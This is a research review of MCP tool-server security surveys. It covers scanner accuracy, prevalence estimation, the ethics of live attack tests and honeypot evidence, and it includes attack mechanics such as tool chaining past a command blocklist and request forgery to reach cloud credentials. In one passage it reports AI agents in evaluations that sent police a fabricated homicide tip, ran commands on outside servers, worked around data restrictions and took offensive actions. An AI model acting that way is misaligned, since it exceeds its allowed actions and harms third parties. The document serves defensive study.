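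A different scanner can give almost the opposite picture of the same population. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes a personal project that indexes 74,101 servers and puts 63 percent of them in its lowest risk band. The project raised 45,525 alerts on 17,852 servers, and more than half of the alerts came from a single low-severity code pattern. The headline rate could therefore change a great deal depending on whether that pattern counts as a risk.

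Schipper also warns that most dashboards show the same green mark for a server with no findings and a server that nobody has examined. In the September 2026 index, 1,944 servers would have received a good grade although the scanner had never read their code. Schipper labels them "insufficient evidence" instead. A survey should leave unexamined servers out of its denominator.

### How review shrinks the findings

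In *Hunt Them All*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser used AI agents to search 19,077 public repositories and reported how many findings remained after each round of checking.

| Stage | Findings checked | Findings kept |
|---|---|---|
| An agent searches the code | | 17,558 |
| The same model removes errors and unproven cases | 17,558 | Just over 15,000 |
| An agent using a different model checks a random sample | 2,287 | 438 |
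| The researchers check by hand | 438 | 93 |

A model asked to criticize its own findings rejected less than 15 percent of them. A different model rejected four in five, and people then rejected four in five of the rest, leaving only 4.1 percent of the 2,287 sampled findings.

Of the 438 findings, 56.4 percent failed because the agent had ignored the context. For example, it might report that an attacker could make a server write to its database when the server already let every user do so. In 17 percent of instances, the agent also disregarded an instruction not to report missing logins, which Oliveira and Fiser had decided not to count as a vulnerability. Much of the drop in findings therefore depends on what the reviewers accept as a flaw, so a stricter or looser team would have reached a different number from the same code.

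The paper's final estimate contains an error. It applies the 4.1 percent to 19,000 repositories to get about 770, with a range of 600 to 1,650. But the 4.1 percent is a share of findings, and the second stage had only about 15,000 findings. Applying the rate to those gives about 610 real flaws, or roughly 500 to 740 allowing for sampling error. The number of vulnerable repositories would be lower still, because some have several flaws.

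Nobody checked the 1,849 findings that the last agent rejected. Oliveira and Fiser allow that the agent may have missed 40 percent of the real flaws. That would require only 62 of the rejected findings (3.4 percent) to be real, so checking a few hundred by hand would have narrowed the estimate considerably.

### Tools that are harmless alone

The scans so far mostly look at one tool at a time. But an agent can combine tools, and two tools on the same server that look safe separately may be dangerous together. Suppose one tool writes files, and another runs commands but refuses those on a list of destructive ones. The second tool checks only the command it is given, not the contents of any file that command runs. An attacker can therefore use the first tool to save a forbidden command in a file and the second to run it.

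Ordinary code analysis misses flaws that arise when one tool's output or side effects feed another tool, because neither tool's code refers to the other. The model or the user connects them while the server is running. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a program for finding such chains, SCAN-MCP, in *Agent Smith in Action*. It matches each tool with the code that runs when someone calls it, and a language model then describes what input the tool accepts and which sensitive operations it performs. The program looks for pairs in which one tool could feed the other, and links up to four tools into a chain. For each suspected flaw, the language model drafts a test and predicts a visible effect, such as a new file. The researchers call the result a reported finding, which becomes a confirmed finding only if a person runs the test in an isolated virtual machine and sees the predicted effect.

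Zha and colleagues ran the program on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, all of them local copies of public code collected between April and July 2025. It produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31 percent) involved a chain. The researchers then checked the program's 150 reports on a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by source and programming language, and confirmed 124 (83 percent). Some of the other 26 may also be real, since a few tests failed only because a login or storage service was missing.

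Nineteen of the 20 chain reports in the sample were correct. To check whether the full chains were needed, the researchers tried to produce each of the 19 effects with only the last tool, from the same starting state, and never succeeded. This is good evidence that surveys rating tools one at a time, as all the counts based on tool names do, will miss some of the danger. SCAN-MCP covers only chains within one server, although an agent is often connected to several.

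The 83 percent is a less secure guide to the full set of 27,123 reports, because the sample turned out to be unlike it:

- The sampled servers had 1.5 reports each, against 2.7 in the full set.
- Chains made up 13 percent of the sampled reports, against 31 percent in the full set.
- Servers with 50 or more tools produced 31 percent of all the chain reports but none of those in the sample.

The reports on the largest servers therefore remain mostly unchecked. The published margin of error (77 to 89 percent) is also too narrow, because it was calculated as if the reports were independent, but the 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers. Zha and colleagues say that the figure of 27,123 should not be read as a count of vulnerabilities.

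### What scanners miss

Precision says nothing about recall, the share of real flaws that a scanner finds. Zha and colleagues ran several other scanners on the same 100 servers and checked every report in the same way:

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, which applies fixed rules | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model | 191 | 70 | 37% |
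| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A language model given the raw code | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP without its filters | 519 | 168 | 32% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |

The last two rows show that the filters raised precision by removing 325 reports that the researchers could not confirm, but also removed 44 real flaws. SCAN-MCP also missed many flaws that other scanners found. For flaws in single tools, its recall was 81 percent against Semgrep's confirmed findings (22 of 27), 39 percent against AI-Infra-Guard's (27 of 70) and 24 percent against those of the language model alone (14 of 58). Its true recall is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in these servers.

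Researchers can measure recall more directly on servers whose flaws they already know. *Unsafe by Flow* tests four programs on 32 published flaws. The general-purpose analyzer CodeQL detected one of them, and Semgrep detected eight. MCPScan, which was written for MCP, detected 11, and the paper's own program detected 30.

In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of them. A Cisco scanner that relies largely on tool descriptions missed 95 of the vulnerable servers and wrongly flagged 32 of the others. MCPSafetyScanner, which probes running servers, missed 83 and wrongly flagged 56. VIPER-MCP, the researchers' own program, missed ten and wrongly flagged none, but the test was biased in its favor because it had originally discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If it found all of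 those again, it missed ten of the other 63, or 16 percent, about twice the published rate of 7.7 percent.

Those tests concern accidental flaws. To test detection of deliberate attacks, Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 types of attack, and ran two scanners on them. mcp-scan detected only four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. AI-Infra-Guard detected at least 63, including every server with harmful start-up code, but it did poorly on misleading text. The generator built the servers from a small stock of parts, including only seven pieces of malicious start-up code. The 120 results are therefore closer to a few dozen independent tests, and an attacker who writes new code could get quite different results.

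### From alert rate to true prevalence

Four quantities connect a scanner's output to the truth. The alert rate, a, is the share of servers that the scanner flags. Precision, p, is the share of flagged servers that are really vulnerable, and recall, r, is the share of vulnerable servers that it flags. The true prevalence, v, is the share of all servers that are vulnerable. Both a × p and r × v give the share of servers that are vulnerable and flagged, so they must be equal, and therefore:

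v = a × p / r

Every quantity here has to count servers, which is why a precision measured per alert doesn't fit.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 servers are vulnerable. A scanner flags 80 of them, along with 180 of the 900 servers that are not vulnerable. The alert rate is 26 percent, precision is 80 / 260, or about 31 percent, and recall is 80 percent. A researcher who reports the alert rate as the share of vulnerable servers overstates the problem by a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the alert rate by precision gives 8 percent, which is slightly too low because it leaves out the 20 vulnerable servers the scanner missed. Dividing that 8 percent by recall gives the correct figure of 10 percent.

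Precision also changes with prevalence, as the formulas in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* show. If only 10 of the 1,000 servers were vulnerable, the same scanner would flag eight of them and 198 sound servers, and its precision would fall to 4 percent. A precision figure from one collection of servers therefore can't be applied to another.

The false-positive rate, f, is the share of sound servers that a scanner flags, and it does not depend on prevalence in this way. With f and recall from a laboratory test, a researcher can estimate prevalence without knowing precision:

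v = (a − f) / (r − f)

In the example this is (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), which again gives 10 percent. Epidemiologists use this correction for imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the correction fails when r equals f, because the test is then as likely to flag a healthy case as a sick one.

In the test by Sun and colleagues, the Cisco scanner flagged vulnerable and sound servers at nearly the same rate, 26.9 percent and 24.6 percent. If it flagged 25 percent of the servers in a survey, correcting for those rates would give an estimated prevalence of 17 percent. If it flagged 26 percent, the estimate would be 60 percent. MCPSafetyScanner flagged sound servers more often than vulnerable ones. No correction can turn either scanner's alert rate into a useful estimate of prevalence, at least for the kinds of flaw in that test.

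### What a copy leaves out

Testing a laboratory copy can confirm a flaw in the code, but a live server's exposure also depends on things the copy lacks, such as the operator's credentials. Researchers run the copy without credentials or with invented ones, so they can show that a tool lets a stranger send any query to a database, but not whether the real password gives access to a table of test data or a company's payroll.

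Published code also lacks the operator's settings. Padilla lists configuration, version differences and software wrapped around the server as reasons the code may not match what is running. An operator may have put an insecure server behind a login, or turned off the login on a secure one. Versions also go out of date quickly. Schipper counted an average of 3,657 new releases a day across the index in the month to 6 September 2026, and Kraishan's drift census also found frequent changes in registry entries.

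Researchers cannot copy some servers, because a company that hosts a tool server for its customers need not publish the code. Such servers may hold some of the most valuable data. Among public projects, Sun and colleagues examined only those in Python, TypeScript and JavaScript, which they estimate make up 83.7 percent of the total.

Public code also doesn't show whether anyone uses it. Schipper found 12,621 new repositories with an MCP server in August 2026, five times as many as in February, and Oliveira and Fiser wondered whether the servers outnumbered their users. A count of repositories gives equal weight to a flaw in an abandoned weekend project, which may affect nobody, and the same flaw in a popular server, which could affect thousands of machines.

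A researcher can get some idea of how widely a server's code is used by comparing the tool names in the laboratory copy with those in a scan database, although this covers only exposed servers. A match doesn't prove that a live server has the flaw found in the copy, because a developer can repair a tool without changing its name.

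## Attack tests on live third-party servers

A laboratory copy of a server lacks the operator's credentials, settings and network, so a researcher studying these has a reason to test the live server. The main published example is Padilla's July 2026 study. Padilla, working alone, ran a program with 34 test modules against 414 live tool servers without first asking their operators. The work led to 68 security advisories, which are formal reports to the affected software's maintainers. At the time of writing, 19 were public and 49 were still confidential.

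### What the program sent

Thirteen of the modules only examine what a server has already published, such as its tool listing. The other 21 send requests to the live server and analyze its replies, which puts them on rung 5 of the ladder of contact.

Some of these requests test for injection, a flaw in which a server treats a caller's input as an instruction. For example, if a tool that looks up customers copies a name into its database query without checking it, a caller can enter text that changes the query. The same mistake in a tool that starts other software can let a caller run commands on the operator's machine. The program sent injection tests to every tool that a server exposed.

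Other requests test for server-side request forgery, in which a caller chooses where the server sends its own requests. A tool that fetches web pages may accept any address, including internal ones that outsiders can't reach directly. This flaw can be serious because, on many cloud machines, an internal service supplies temporary passwords for the operator's cloud account.

The program also asked for files outside the folders a server is meant to share, sent malformed messages, and tried to insert a false tool into the server's list. Most of the signs it looked for have innocent explanations too:

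| Test | Reply that counted as a sign of a flaw | Servers flagged | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database and command input | The test text came back, the reply was slow, or an error message revealed how the server had processed the input | 38 | The tool repeats whatever it receives in its error messages |
| Fetching an internal address | A delay of more than five seconds, or text typical of the internal service | 29 | The connection timed out |
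| Files outside the shared folders | A reply of unusual length, or signs of a file's contents | 24 | An error message differs in length from a normal reply |
| Malformed messages | Internal details in an error message | 52 | The leak is real but trivial |

### The case for testing live servers

Some flaws exist only in the deployed system. For example, whether a tool can reach the passwords for a cloud account depends on the operator's network.

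The tests also led to repairs. Padilla describes three cases in detail: a document-search server open to database injection, a document-processing server that fetched any address, and an AI service in which a caller's text could override the model's standing instructions. All three now have fixes. Most MCP server developers are individuals without a security contact, and quite possibly nobody else would have told them about the flaws. Some fixed the flaw within 24 hours of hearing about it, while others did not reply for weeks.

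This argument is weaker for flaws in the code itself. Padilla traces all three cases to poor input checking, and each advisory names the affected software package and versions, so a researcher could have installed the package and sent the same input to a copy. Padilla argues that such flaws "require live behavioral probing against deployed infrastructure", but is comparing live probing with methods that only read tool specifications. Running a laboratory copy also reveals behavior. Only the claim about reaching cloud passwords clearly depended on the live deployment.

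The advisories go to the maintainers of the software, who may not run the server that Padilla tested. An operator who uses someone else's package is still exposed until they install the new version.

### The safeguards compared with the methods

Some of Padilla's safeguards clearly reduced the risk. The program ran no denial-of-service tests, which try to overload a server. According to the ethics section, Padilla capped simultaneous connections at three per domain on shared cloud platforms and one for standalone IP addresses. The method section gives the same cap for shared platforms but none for other domains. That passage is about the discovery scan, so the attack tests may have had stricter limits. Neither cap limits the total number of requests or what each request does, and one call to a tool that deletes records can do more harm than a thousand visits to a home page.

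Padilla's assurance that "no document content was read or retained" in the database case is less convincing. Padilla sent input that widened a search to match extra records, and took a much larger reply as proof of the flaw. That reply carried the extra content to the tester's machine. Padilla may never have looked at it, which limits the harm, but the operator had still lost control of it. The program's reports also include the request and reply behind each finding, so keeping no content would require removing it from those reports.

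Padilla describes the database input as read-only, but its effect depends on the tool that receives it. Input that makes a search tool return more records than the operator intended could make a deletion tool delete more records than intended.

The internal-address tests have a similar problem. In the ethics section, Padilla writes that confirmation relied on timing and that the tests retrieved no content from the cloud service. But according to the method section, text typical of that service also counts as confirmation, and a tester who sees such text has received content from the service. Elsewhere, Padilla promises not to keep retrieved material "beyond the reproduction evidence embedded in the GHSA record" (the advisory), which implies that an advisory could contain some of it.

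Padilla also states that the tests changed nothing on the servers. Yet the false-tool test succeeds when the server's own tool list changes, so a positive result may mean that the test modified the server. Other clients could then read the false entry until someone removed it, and Padilla describes no clean-up step.

#### What a delay can show

In the case involving cloud passwords, the tool took 11.9 seconds to respond when asked to contact the internal service and 0.3 seconds when asked to contact another address. Padilla concluded that the server could reach the service and that the passwords were therefore accessible. But the delay is poor evidence that the service answered. Such services normally respond in a fraction of a second, so a wait of nearly 12 seconds looks more like a failed connection, and the other address may have failed faster. The tool did have a flaw, because it accepted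 any address, and the maintainer fixed this by restricting it to approved sites.

A sleeping host, a queue or a rate limit can also slow a reply. If such unrelated causes add more than five seconds to one test call in 50, a researcher who makes one comparison on each of 200 servers would expect four false findings. Requiring the same delay in three comparisons would reduce the chance of a false finding to one in 125,000 per server, if the delays were independent. They often aren't, because an overloaded server may stay slow for hours. The researcher should therefore alternate between the two destinations and spread the comparisons over several days. Even then, a consistent delay could mean that the server consistently fails to connect.

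#### Unmeasured errors

Padilla did not report how often each module raises a false alarm or misses a real flaw. The program gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100, using thresholds that Padilla calls heuristics. Findings that score at least 40 appear in its output, and those that score at least 70 also go to manual review. For the most serious ones, Padilla built a separate demonstration and ran it against the live server as a further attack test.

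Because of this review, the 68 advisories are better evidence than the counts in the table above. But the same person wrote the tests and judged the results, and Padilla acknowledges that this leaves room for confirmation bias. The program flagged 275 combinations of server and flaw type, excluding login problems. Padilla does not report how many of these reached manual review or how many the review rejected. Neither number can be worked out from the 68 advisories, since one advisory can cover several findings and some real findings may not merit one.

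#### Permission and publication

Citing the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computer research, Padilla argues that the study showed respect for persons because the servers were publicly reachable without a login and the study kept no personal information. But a server's being reachable is weak evidence of what its operator has agreed to. Someone who exposed a private server by mistake has not agreed to let strangers use it, let alone attack it.

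Padilla adds that the tests did not try or bypass any credentials. However, the program has a module for bypassing OAuth, and 34 of the 414 servers apparently used OAuth. Padilla reports leaving out only the denial-of-service modules, so it is unclear whether the OAuth module ran on those 34.

All advisories were supposed to stay confidential for at least 90 days. But Padilla produced the 68 advisories in about ten weeks, so the 19 public ones probably came out before the 90 days were up, after maintainers had acknowledged the flaws. Publishing early is normal once a fix is available. When private reporting was unavailable, Padilla opened an issue in the project's repository. Anyone can read a public project's issues, so this could also have alerted attackers, depending on how much detail the issue contained.

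### Why a tool call is riskier than a web request

Web browsers use one type of request to fetch pages and others to submit data. By convention, a fetch request should not change anything on the site. Some websites break this convention, but an ordinary web scanner that only fetches pages will rarely cause harm.

MCP's request format does not distinguish tool calls that read data from those that change it. A request to look up the weather and a request to delete a database differ only in the tool's name and inputs. The caller must rely on the server's own safety labels and descriptions, which are often missing or incomplete. Under the standard's defaults, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool may be destructive.

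A call can also affect people who have nothing to do with the server. If a tool sends email, the test text may arrive in a stranger's inbox under the operator's name. A purchasing tool may place an order, and a tool that queries a paid AI model may add to the operator's bill. The researcher usually can't undo any of this. A call with deliberately strange input may still succeed, because a messaging tool may accept any text. Many tests also need an ordinary call for comparison, and that call can have the same side effects.

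Padilla does not describe excluding tools that send, buy or delete. One test calls an arbitrary tool to see whether the tool listing changes afterwards. In the audit that The Vibeish recounts, 15 percent of servers without authentication had tools that act on the outside world. At the same rate, about 60 of Padilla's 414 servers would have had them. Padilla reports no accidents, but also no attempt to look for any, and the tester would not see most side effects. Wiz removed much of the risk by avoiding tools that write or delete, but it still had to trust that the remaining tools only read data.

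AI agents can now run tests of this kind, and may take actions that the researcher never planned. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms and worked around restrictions on data. None was an attack test on a tool server, but one shows the problem with relying on instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts how Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. On 18 July it sent police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, which Anthropic discovered 72 days later. Telling an agent that its targets are real may not be enough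 either. In a September analysis of separate security incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. A researcher who uses an agent for attack tests should restrict the addresses and tools it can reach, using software that the agent cannot change.

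### Safer designs

Several designs can answer part of the same question with less risk to other people:

| Design | How it reduces harm | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's own accounts | The test targets only records that the researcher created | Servers that have no accounts |
| A researcher-owned endpoint | The server contacts a harmless address instead of an internal one | Whether internal systems would answer |
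| The operator's consent | The operator can provide a test system, exclude dangerous tools and watch for side effects | Operators who refuse or do not reply |
| A bug bounty program | The organization states which systems and methods it permits | Most servers run by individual developers |
| A laboratory copy | The attack runs on the researcher's machine | The operator's credentials, settings and network |

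Researchers' own accounts work well for testing whether a login keeps users' data separate. The researcher creates two accounts, puts an invented record in one and tries to read it from the other. Zhou and colleagues used their own accounts to confirm flaws in OAuth logins. This is safer than testing with other people's accounts, but it still runs the operator's code and can leave registrations behind.

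A researcher-owned endpoint is a safer and more informative test for request forgery than a delay. The researcher sets up a web address for each server under test and asks the tool to fetch it. A visit in the endpoint's log is direct evidence that something fetched the address. The visitor may occasionally be a security product that checks links, so the researcher should compare the time and origin of the visit with those of the tool call. Padilla used such an endpoint but also tried internal addresses. The endpoint alone can't show whether the server would reach an internal system, but a maintainer rarely needs that proof to repair a tool that fetches any address it is given.

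A bug bounty program rewards people who report flaws under published rules. Those rules may cover a company's website but not its tool server, or prohibit automated tests, so a program does not necessarily permit every test. A single operator can give more precise consent. The operator can also check the server's logs and may be able to confirm whether a test worked without sending the researcher any data.

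Asking for consent makes it harder to estimate how common a flaw is, because careful operators may be more willing to agree. Suppose a researcher asks 100 randomly chosen operators, 30 agree, and three of those 30 have the flaw. The share among all 100 could be anywhere from 3 percent, if none of the other 70 has it, to 73 percent, if they all do.

Testing without consent does not remove this uncertainty. Padilla left 226 of the 640 confirmed servers out of the attack tests, mostly for reasons that could be related to their security. Even if all 38 flags for database and command input were correct, and the program missed no such flaws on the servers it tested, the share of the 640 with these flaws could be from 6 to 41 percent.

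A sensible approach is to find the flaw in a laboratory copy, then ask the operator to check the live server. This gives the operator nearly all the information a live attack test would, and lets them decide whether to run the final test, since they would have to deal with the consequences. The approach fails when the code is private and the operator doesn't reply. In those cases, live testing without consent would add the most information, but the researcher would also know the least about the possible side effects.

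Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, found database injection, missing authentication and exposed data in three published MCP servers for databases. One of the flaws has the maximum severity rating of 10. Anyone can install these servers and connect them to a database of made-up records, so testers can confirm such flaws without accessing other people's data.

### One type of flaw, five organizations

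In October 2026, Stanciuc reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organizations had fixed server-side request forgery in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had reported the flaw to all five.

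The mistakes were similar but not identical. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, the US government's entry for the Google flaw, Google's software partly checked the caller's input but did not safely control redirects. An acceptable web address could therefore send the software on to a forbidden one. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.0 out of 10. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content, and only one of them checked the address against an approved list. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so JPMorgan apparently introduced the flaw.

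Google's fix is the best documented, since its advisory credits Mohiuddin. Most of the details about the others come from his own account.

Mohiuddin could have found the Google and JPMorgan flaws without testing anyone's live system, because both organizations publish the code. NVD's entry supports this because it identifies a source file and a range of software versions rather than a particular deployment. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft that Mohiuddin published in June, describes an open-source tool that automatically detects common MCP flaws. It is unclear whether he used that tool for these five reports, or whether he sent test input to either government's live server. The case shows that independent reports can lead large organizations to fix their servers, but it does not show that live attack tests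 were necessary.

In May, Mohiuddin had predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would make this mistake, and he regards the five reports as confirmation. They show that the mistake isn't confined to one project or to inexperienced developers. But a researcher who looks for a common flaw in enough servers will probably find it several times, and a rate can't be calculated from five cases without knowing how many servers he examined. Padilla's tests flagged 29 of 414 servers (7 percent) for the same type of flaw, but nobody has measured how many of those flags are correct.

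## Decoy servers: who scans and who attacks

Scans and attack tests can show that a tool server is open or flawed, but not whether anyone is trying to exploit it. To study that, researchers set up decoy servers and record what each visitor sends. A decoy has no real users, so every connection comes from someone who was scanning for servers or found it by chance.

A low-interaction decoy only returns prepared replies. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) describes one that imitated three healthcare protocols for nine months. The decoy recorded scans from 1,283 addresses, 59 percent of which scanned it more than once, but it gave visitors nothing to steal or break. A high-interaction decoy runs real software, so visitors can carry out attacks, which the researcher has to stop before they harm anyone else.

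A decoy's log records how far each visitor gets on the ladder of contact. A handshake or a request for the tool listing looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal. Intent becomes clearer on rung 4, for instance when a visitor calls a command tool to search for passwords. The log doesn't show how often real servers are harmed, because the researcher has left the decoy open on purpose and often stocked it with bait.

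### Exposure and attack in 2021

Some of the best evidence on whether exposure leads to attack is older than MCP. *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (Karl, Musch and colleagues, 2022) combined an internet scan for 18 applications with decoys running the same software. These applications, which include website builders, code notebooks and systems for managing groups of machines, can give strangers control if the login is missing. The scan covered the IPv4 address space on 3 June 2021, using only requests that change nothing, and found 4,221 hosts with missing authentication. More than half were still open four weeks later. Only 139 had fixed the problem and stayed online, and in some of those cases an attacker may have set the password.

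Six days after the scan, the researchers put one decoy for each application online for four weeks. They counted an attack only when a visitor ran a system command, and treated commands from one address within 15 minutes as a single attack. They recorded 2,195 attacks on seven of the 18 decoys. In the sample they examined, most attackers were installing software to mine cryptocurrency. The table lists the seven attacked applications and the three most exposed of the others.

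| Application | Exposed hosts | Attacks on the decoy | Hours to first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomad | 729 | 0 | |
| Docker | 657 | 132 | 6.7 |
| Hadoop | 556 | 1,921 | 0.8 |
| Kubernetes | 495 | 0 | |
| phpMyAdmin | 396 | 0 | |
| WordPress | 345 | 9 | 2.8 |
| Jupyter Notebook | 313 | 99 | 48.0 |
| Jenkins | 80 | 4 | 172.4 |
| Jupyter Lab | 53 | 29 | 133.7 |
| Grav | 4 | 1 | 355.1 |

Just over half of the exposed hosts (2,213 of 4,221) ran software whose decoy recorded no attack. Across all 18 applications, the rank correlation between the number of exposed hosts and the number of attacks is about 0.33, where 1 means the two rankings match and 0 means no relation. With so few applications, chance could produce a value of that size.

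Nomad and Hadoop both manage groups of machines, and both let a stranger run code if no login is set up. The difference in attacks on them probably comes from attackers' habits. Five attackers made 1,492 of the 2,195 attacks, so the results could change quickly if one of them started targeting Nomad.

The zeros also don't rule out occasional attacks. If attacks arrive independently at a constant average rate of one every nine days, a decoy still has about a 5 percent chance of recording none in four weeks. Using phpMyAdmin, a control panel for databases, only to read records would apparently not have counted as an attack, although reading private data is one of the main risks with tool servers.

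### Scan databases as visitors

Some of a decoy's visitors are scanning companies. *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) studied four of the scan databases that researchers use to find exposed servers: Censys, Shodan, FOFA and ZoomEye. Some servers repeat a visitor's IP address in their replies, for example in an error message, so a scan database that publishes such a reply also reveals its own scanner's address. The researchers collected these published replies from March 2023 to March 2024 and identified 1,407 scanner addresses.

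Over the same year, the researchers ran 28 decoys in Tokyo, Singapore, Beijing and Shenzhen. Twenty of them imitated the management pages of internet-connected devices and contained fake camera images and settings files. The decoys recorded 7.4 million requests from 839 of the scanner addresses. The researchers counted each network packet as a request, so the number of separate visits was much lower.

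| Scan database | Scanner addresses identified | Addresses seen at the decoys | Offers an opt-out | Logs in to file servers anonymously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 481 | 140 | Yes | No |
| Shodan | 91 | 81 | No | Yes |
| FOFA | 668 | 579 | No | Yes |
| ZoomEye | 167 | 39 | No | Yes |

Operators have few good ways to avoid these scans. FOFA replaced its addresses about every three months, so a blocklist soon went out of date. Moving a service to a port near the usual one did not reliably hide it either, because the scanners also tried nearby ports.

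Wu and colleagues argue that a scanner should stop once it has confirmed what kind of service is running, but all four companies went further on at least some services. According to the paper's introduction, all four attempted anonymous logins and listed the contents of databases. The detailed results, however, show that Censys did not log in to file servers, though it did request configuration details from databases and published names, email addresses and phone numbers from company directories. Shodan went furthest. It tried 25 sensitive paths for camera settings and live images on the decoys, and it published the keys (the names of stored entries) of 68,543 Redis databases. All four companies told the researchers that they scanned only home pages and similar public files, then stopped replying when asked about the discrepancy.

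Most of the evidence on databases comes from the companies' own published records, not from the decoys. The researchers read 100 of these records per service. The records are strong evidence that the scanners collected the data, but they don't show how often.

The observations end in March 2024, and the companies may have changed their login attempts or opt-outs since then. Censys now also collects MCP tool listings. Wu and colleagues propose that scanners stop after the handshake, which would rule out even requesting the tool listing. This standard is stricter than the practice of most MCP surveys, and it matters for the ethics of relying on scan databases.

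The study also shows that a decoy's log is poor evidence of a visitor's identity. Visitors from fourteen addresses identified themselves as Censys scanners, but Censys confirmed that they were fake. Attackers also reached the decoys from addresses that FOFA and ZoomEye no longer used.

### From quiet decoys to active attacks

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, set up MCP decoys in three configurations in autumn 2025. One was open to anyone, one required an API key, and one imitated a developer's server with an exposed key, to see whether anyone would use it. Scanners found every decoy within days, but they sent only the general web and login probes that any new machine receives. No visitor sent an attack designed for MCP. GreyNoise's wider monitoring did show a growing number of scans for MCP servers.

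GreyNoise's summary gives neither the number of decoys nor how long they ran, so readers can't calculate the highest attack rate consistent with the result. Ten decoys with no attacks in a month would imply a much lower maximum rate than three with none in a week. A commentary from 7 November 2025, *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots*, calls it strange that the decoys recorded no internet-wide scans by security companies. It also notes that GreyNoise did not try a server whose code is public on GitHub, where an attacker could study it in advance.

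Attacks appeared soon afterwards. OffSeq's *GreyNoise Labs Weekly OAST Report* (2026) summarizes three campaigns that GreyNoise's research group observed from 3 to 9 January, one of which used command injection against MCP servers. Around the same time, Cohen and Fogel (2026), of Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days on a decoy that imitated exposed AI services. One criminal operation was reselling access to other people's AI models, and a separate campaign was looking for MCP servers. The 35,000 sessions include attacks on all the imitated services, not just tool servers.

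By July 2026 even an ordinary website was likely to be scanned for MCP servers. Santander Pelaez examined the logs of a small web host for the SANS Internet Storm Center. The host was not a decoy and ran no AI software. In 14 days, 49 addresses sent it valid MCP handshakes, more than sent any other type of probe in the logs. Scanners also looked for exposed language models and for the settings and credential files of AI coding assistants. The AI-related probes totaled only about 200 requests.

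One scanning company could account for all 49 addresses, which Santander Pelaez took as a sign that more than one researcher was scanning. In the earlier study, FOFA alone used 579 addresses to contact the 28 decoys. The search for credential files is better evidence of bad intent, because counting servers doesn't require anyone's stored credentials.

The most detailed results for an MCP decoy come from May to July 2026. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform*, which summarizes other researchers' work, reports that about 1,000 sources reached an MCP server that required no login. Of these, 596 used the protocol, and 24 of those (4 percent) exploited the server. The 24 ran 628 shell commands, read files 255 times and looked up stored secrets 248 times. Four tried to break out of the container that isolated the decoy from its host machine. Someone later used three credentials taken from the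 decoy on a live Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run AI models.

Most of the 596 therefore stopped before doing anything clearly hostile, as a survey would. The 24 sources may represent fewer than 24 attackers, since Karl and colleagues found one attacker who used 14 addresses.

Other decoys recorded attacks on the software around tool servers. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers several kinds of AI software, including LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to AI models and MCP servers. Attackers exploited two flaws in its MCP functions. One made the gateway accept any token as a valid login. The other let callers run any command through a feature for testing a new MCP server before saving its settings. Attackers used this second flaw to install cryptocurrency miners, and their code returned a valid MCP handshake so that the test appeared to succeed.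 Wiz does not report how many attacks it saw.

Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on a worldwide network of AI decoys. Attackers were exploiting a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its publication. Some also used exposed AI services to run their own hacking agents against other targets. The security company Sekoia ran a decoy of Flowise, a platform for building agents. One attacker stole the decoy's credentials and tried to misuse its agent.

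These totals are not comparable, because Karl's team required a successful command, while Zenity counted attempts and Pillar Security counted sessions. The change since autumn 2025 nevertheless looks real, because several organizations observed it with different decoys. Some evidence also comes from sources other than decoys. Callahan's *NadMesh Botnet Marks the Shift From AI Compute Theft to Credential Harvesting* describes a network of hijacked machines, discovered in July 2026, whose operators put MCP exploitation at the top of their target list.

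### How far exposure predicts attack

An exposed tool server will probably be scanned within days. Attacks are much harder to predict because they depend on which software attackers already know how to exploit and what they can gain from it. The number of exposed servers is a poor guide to either factor.

A decoy can exaggerate the danger to a typical server. The decoy that recorded 24 exploiting sources evidently offered visitors a way to run commands, read files and retrieve secrets. Fewer than 1 percent of the services in Censys's April survey had a tool named for running commands. The decoy's results are most relevant to servers with such tools, and applying its attack rate to every open weather or documentation server would greatly overstate the risk.

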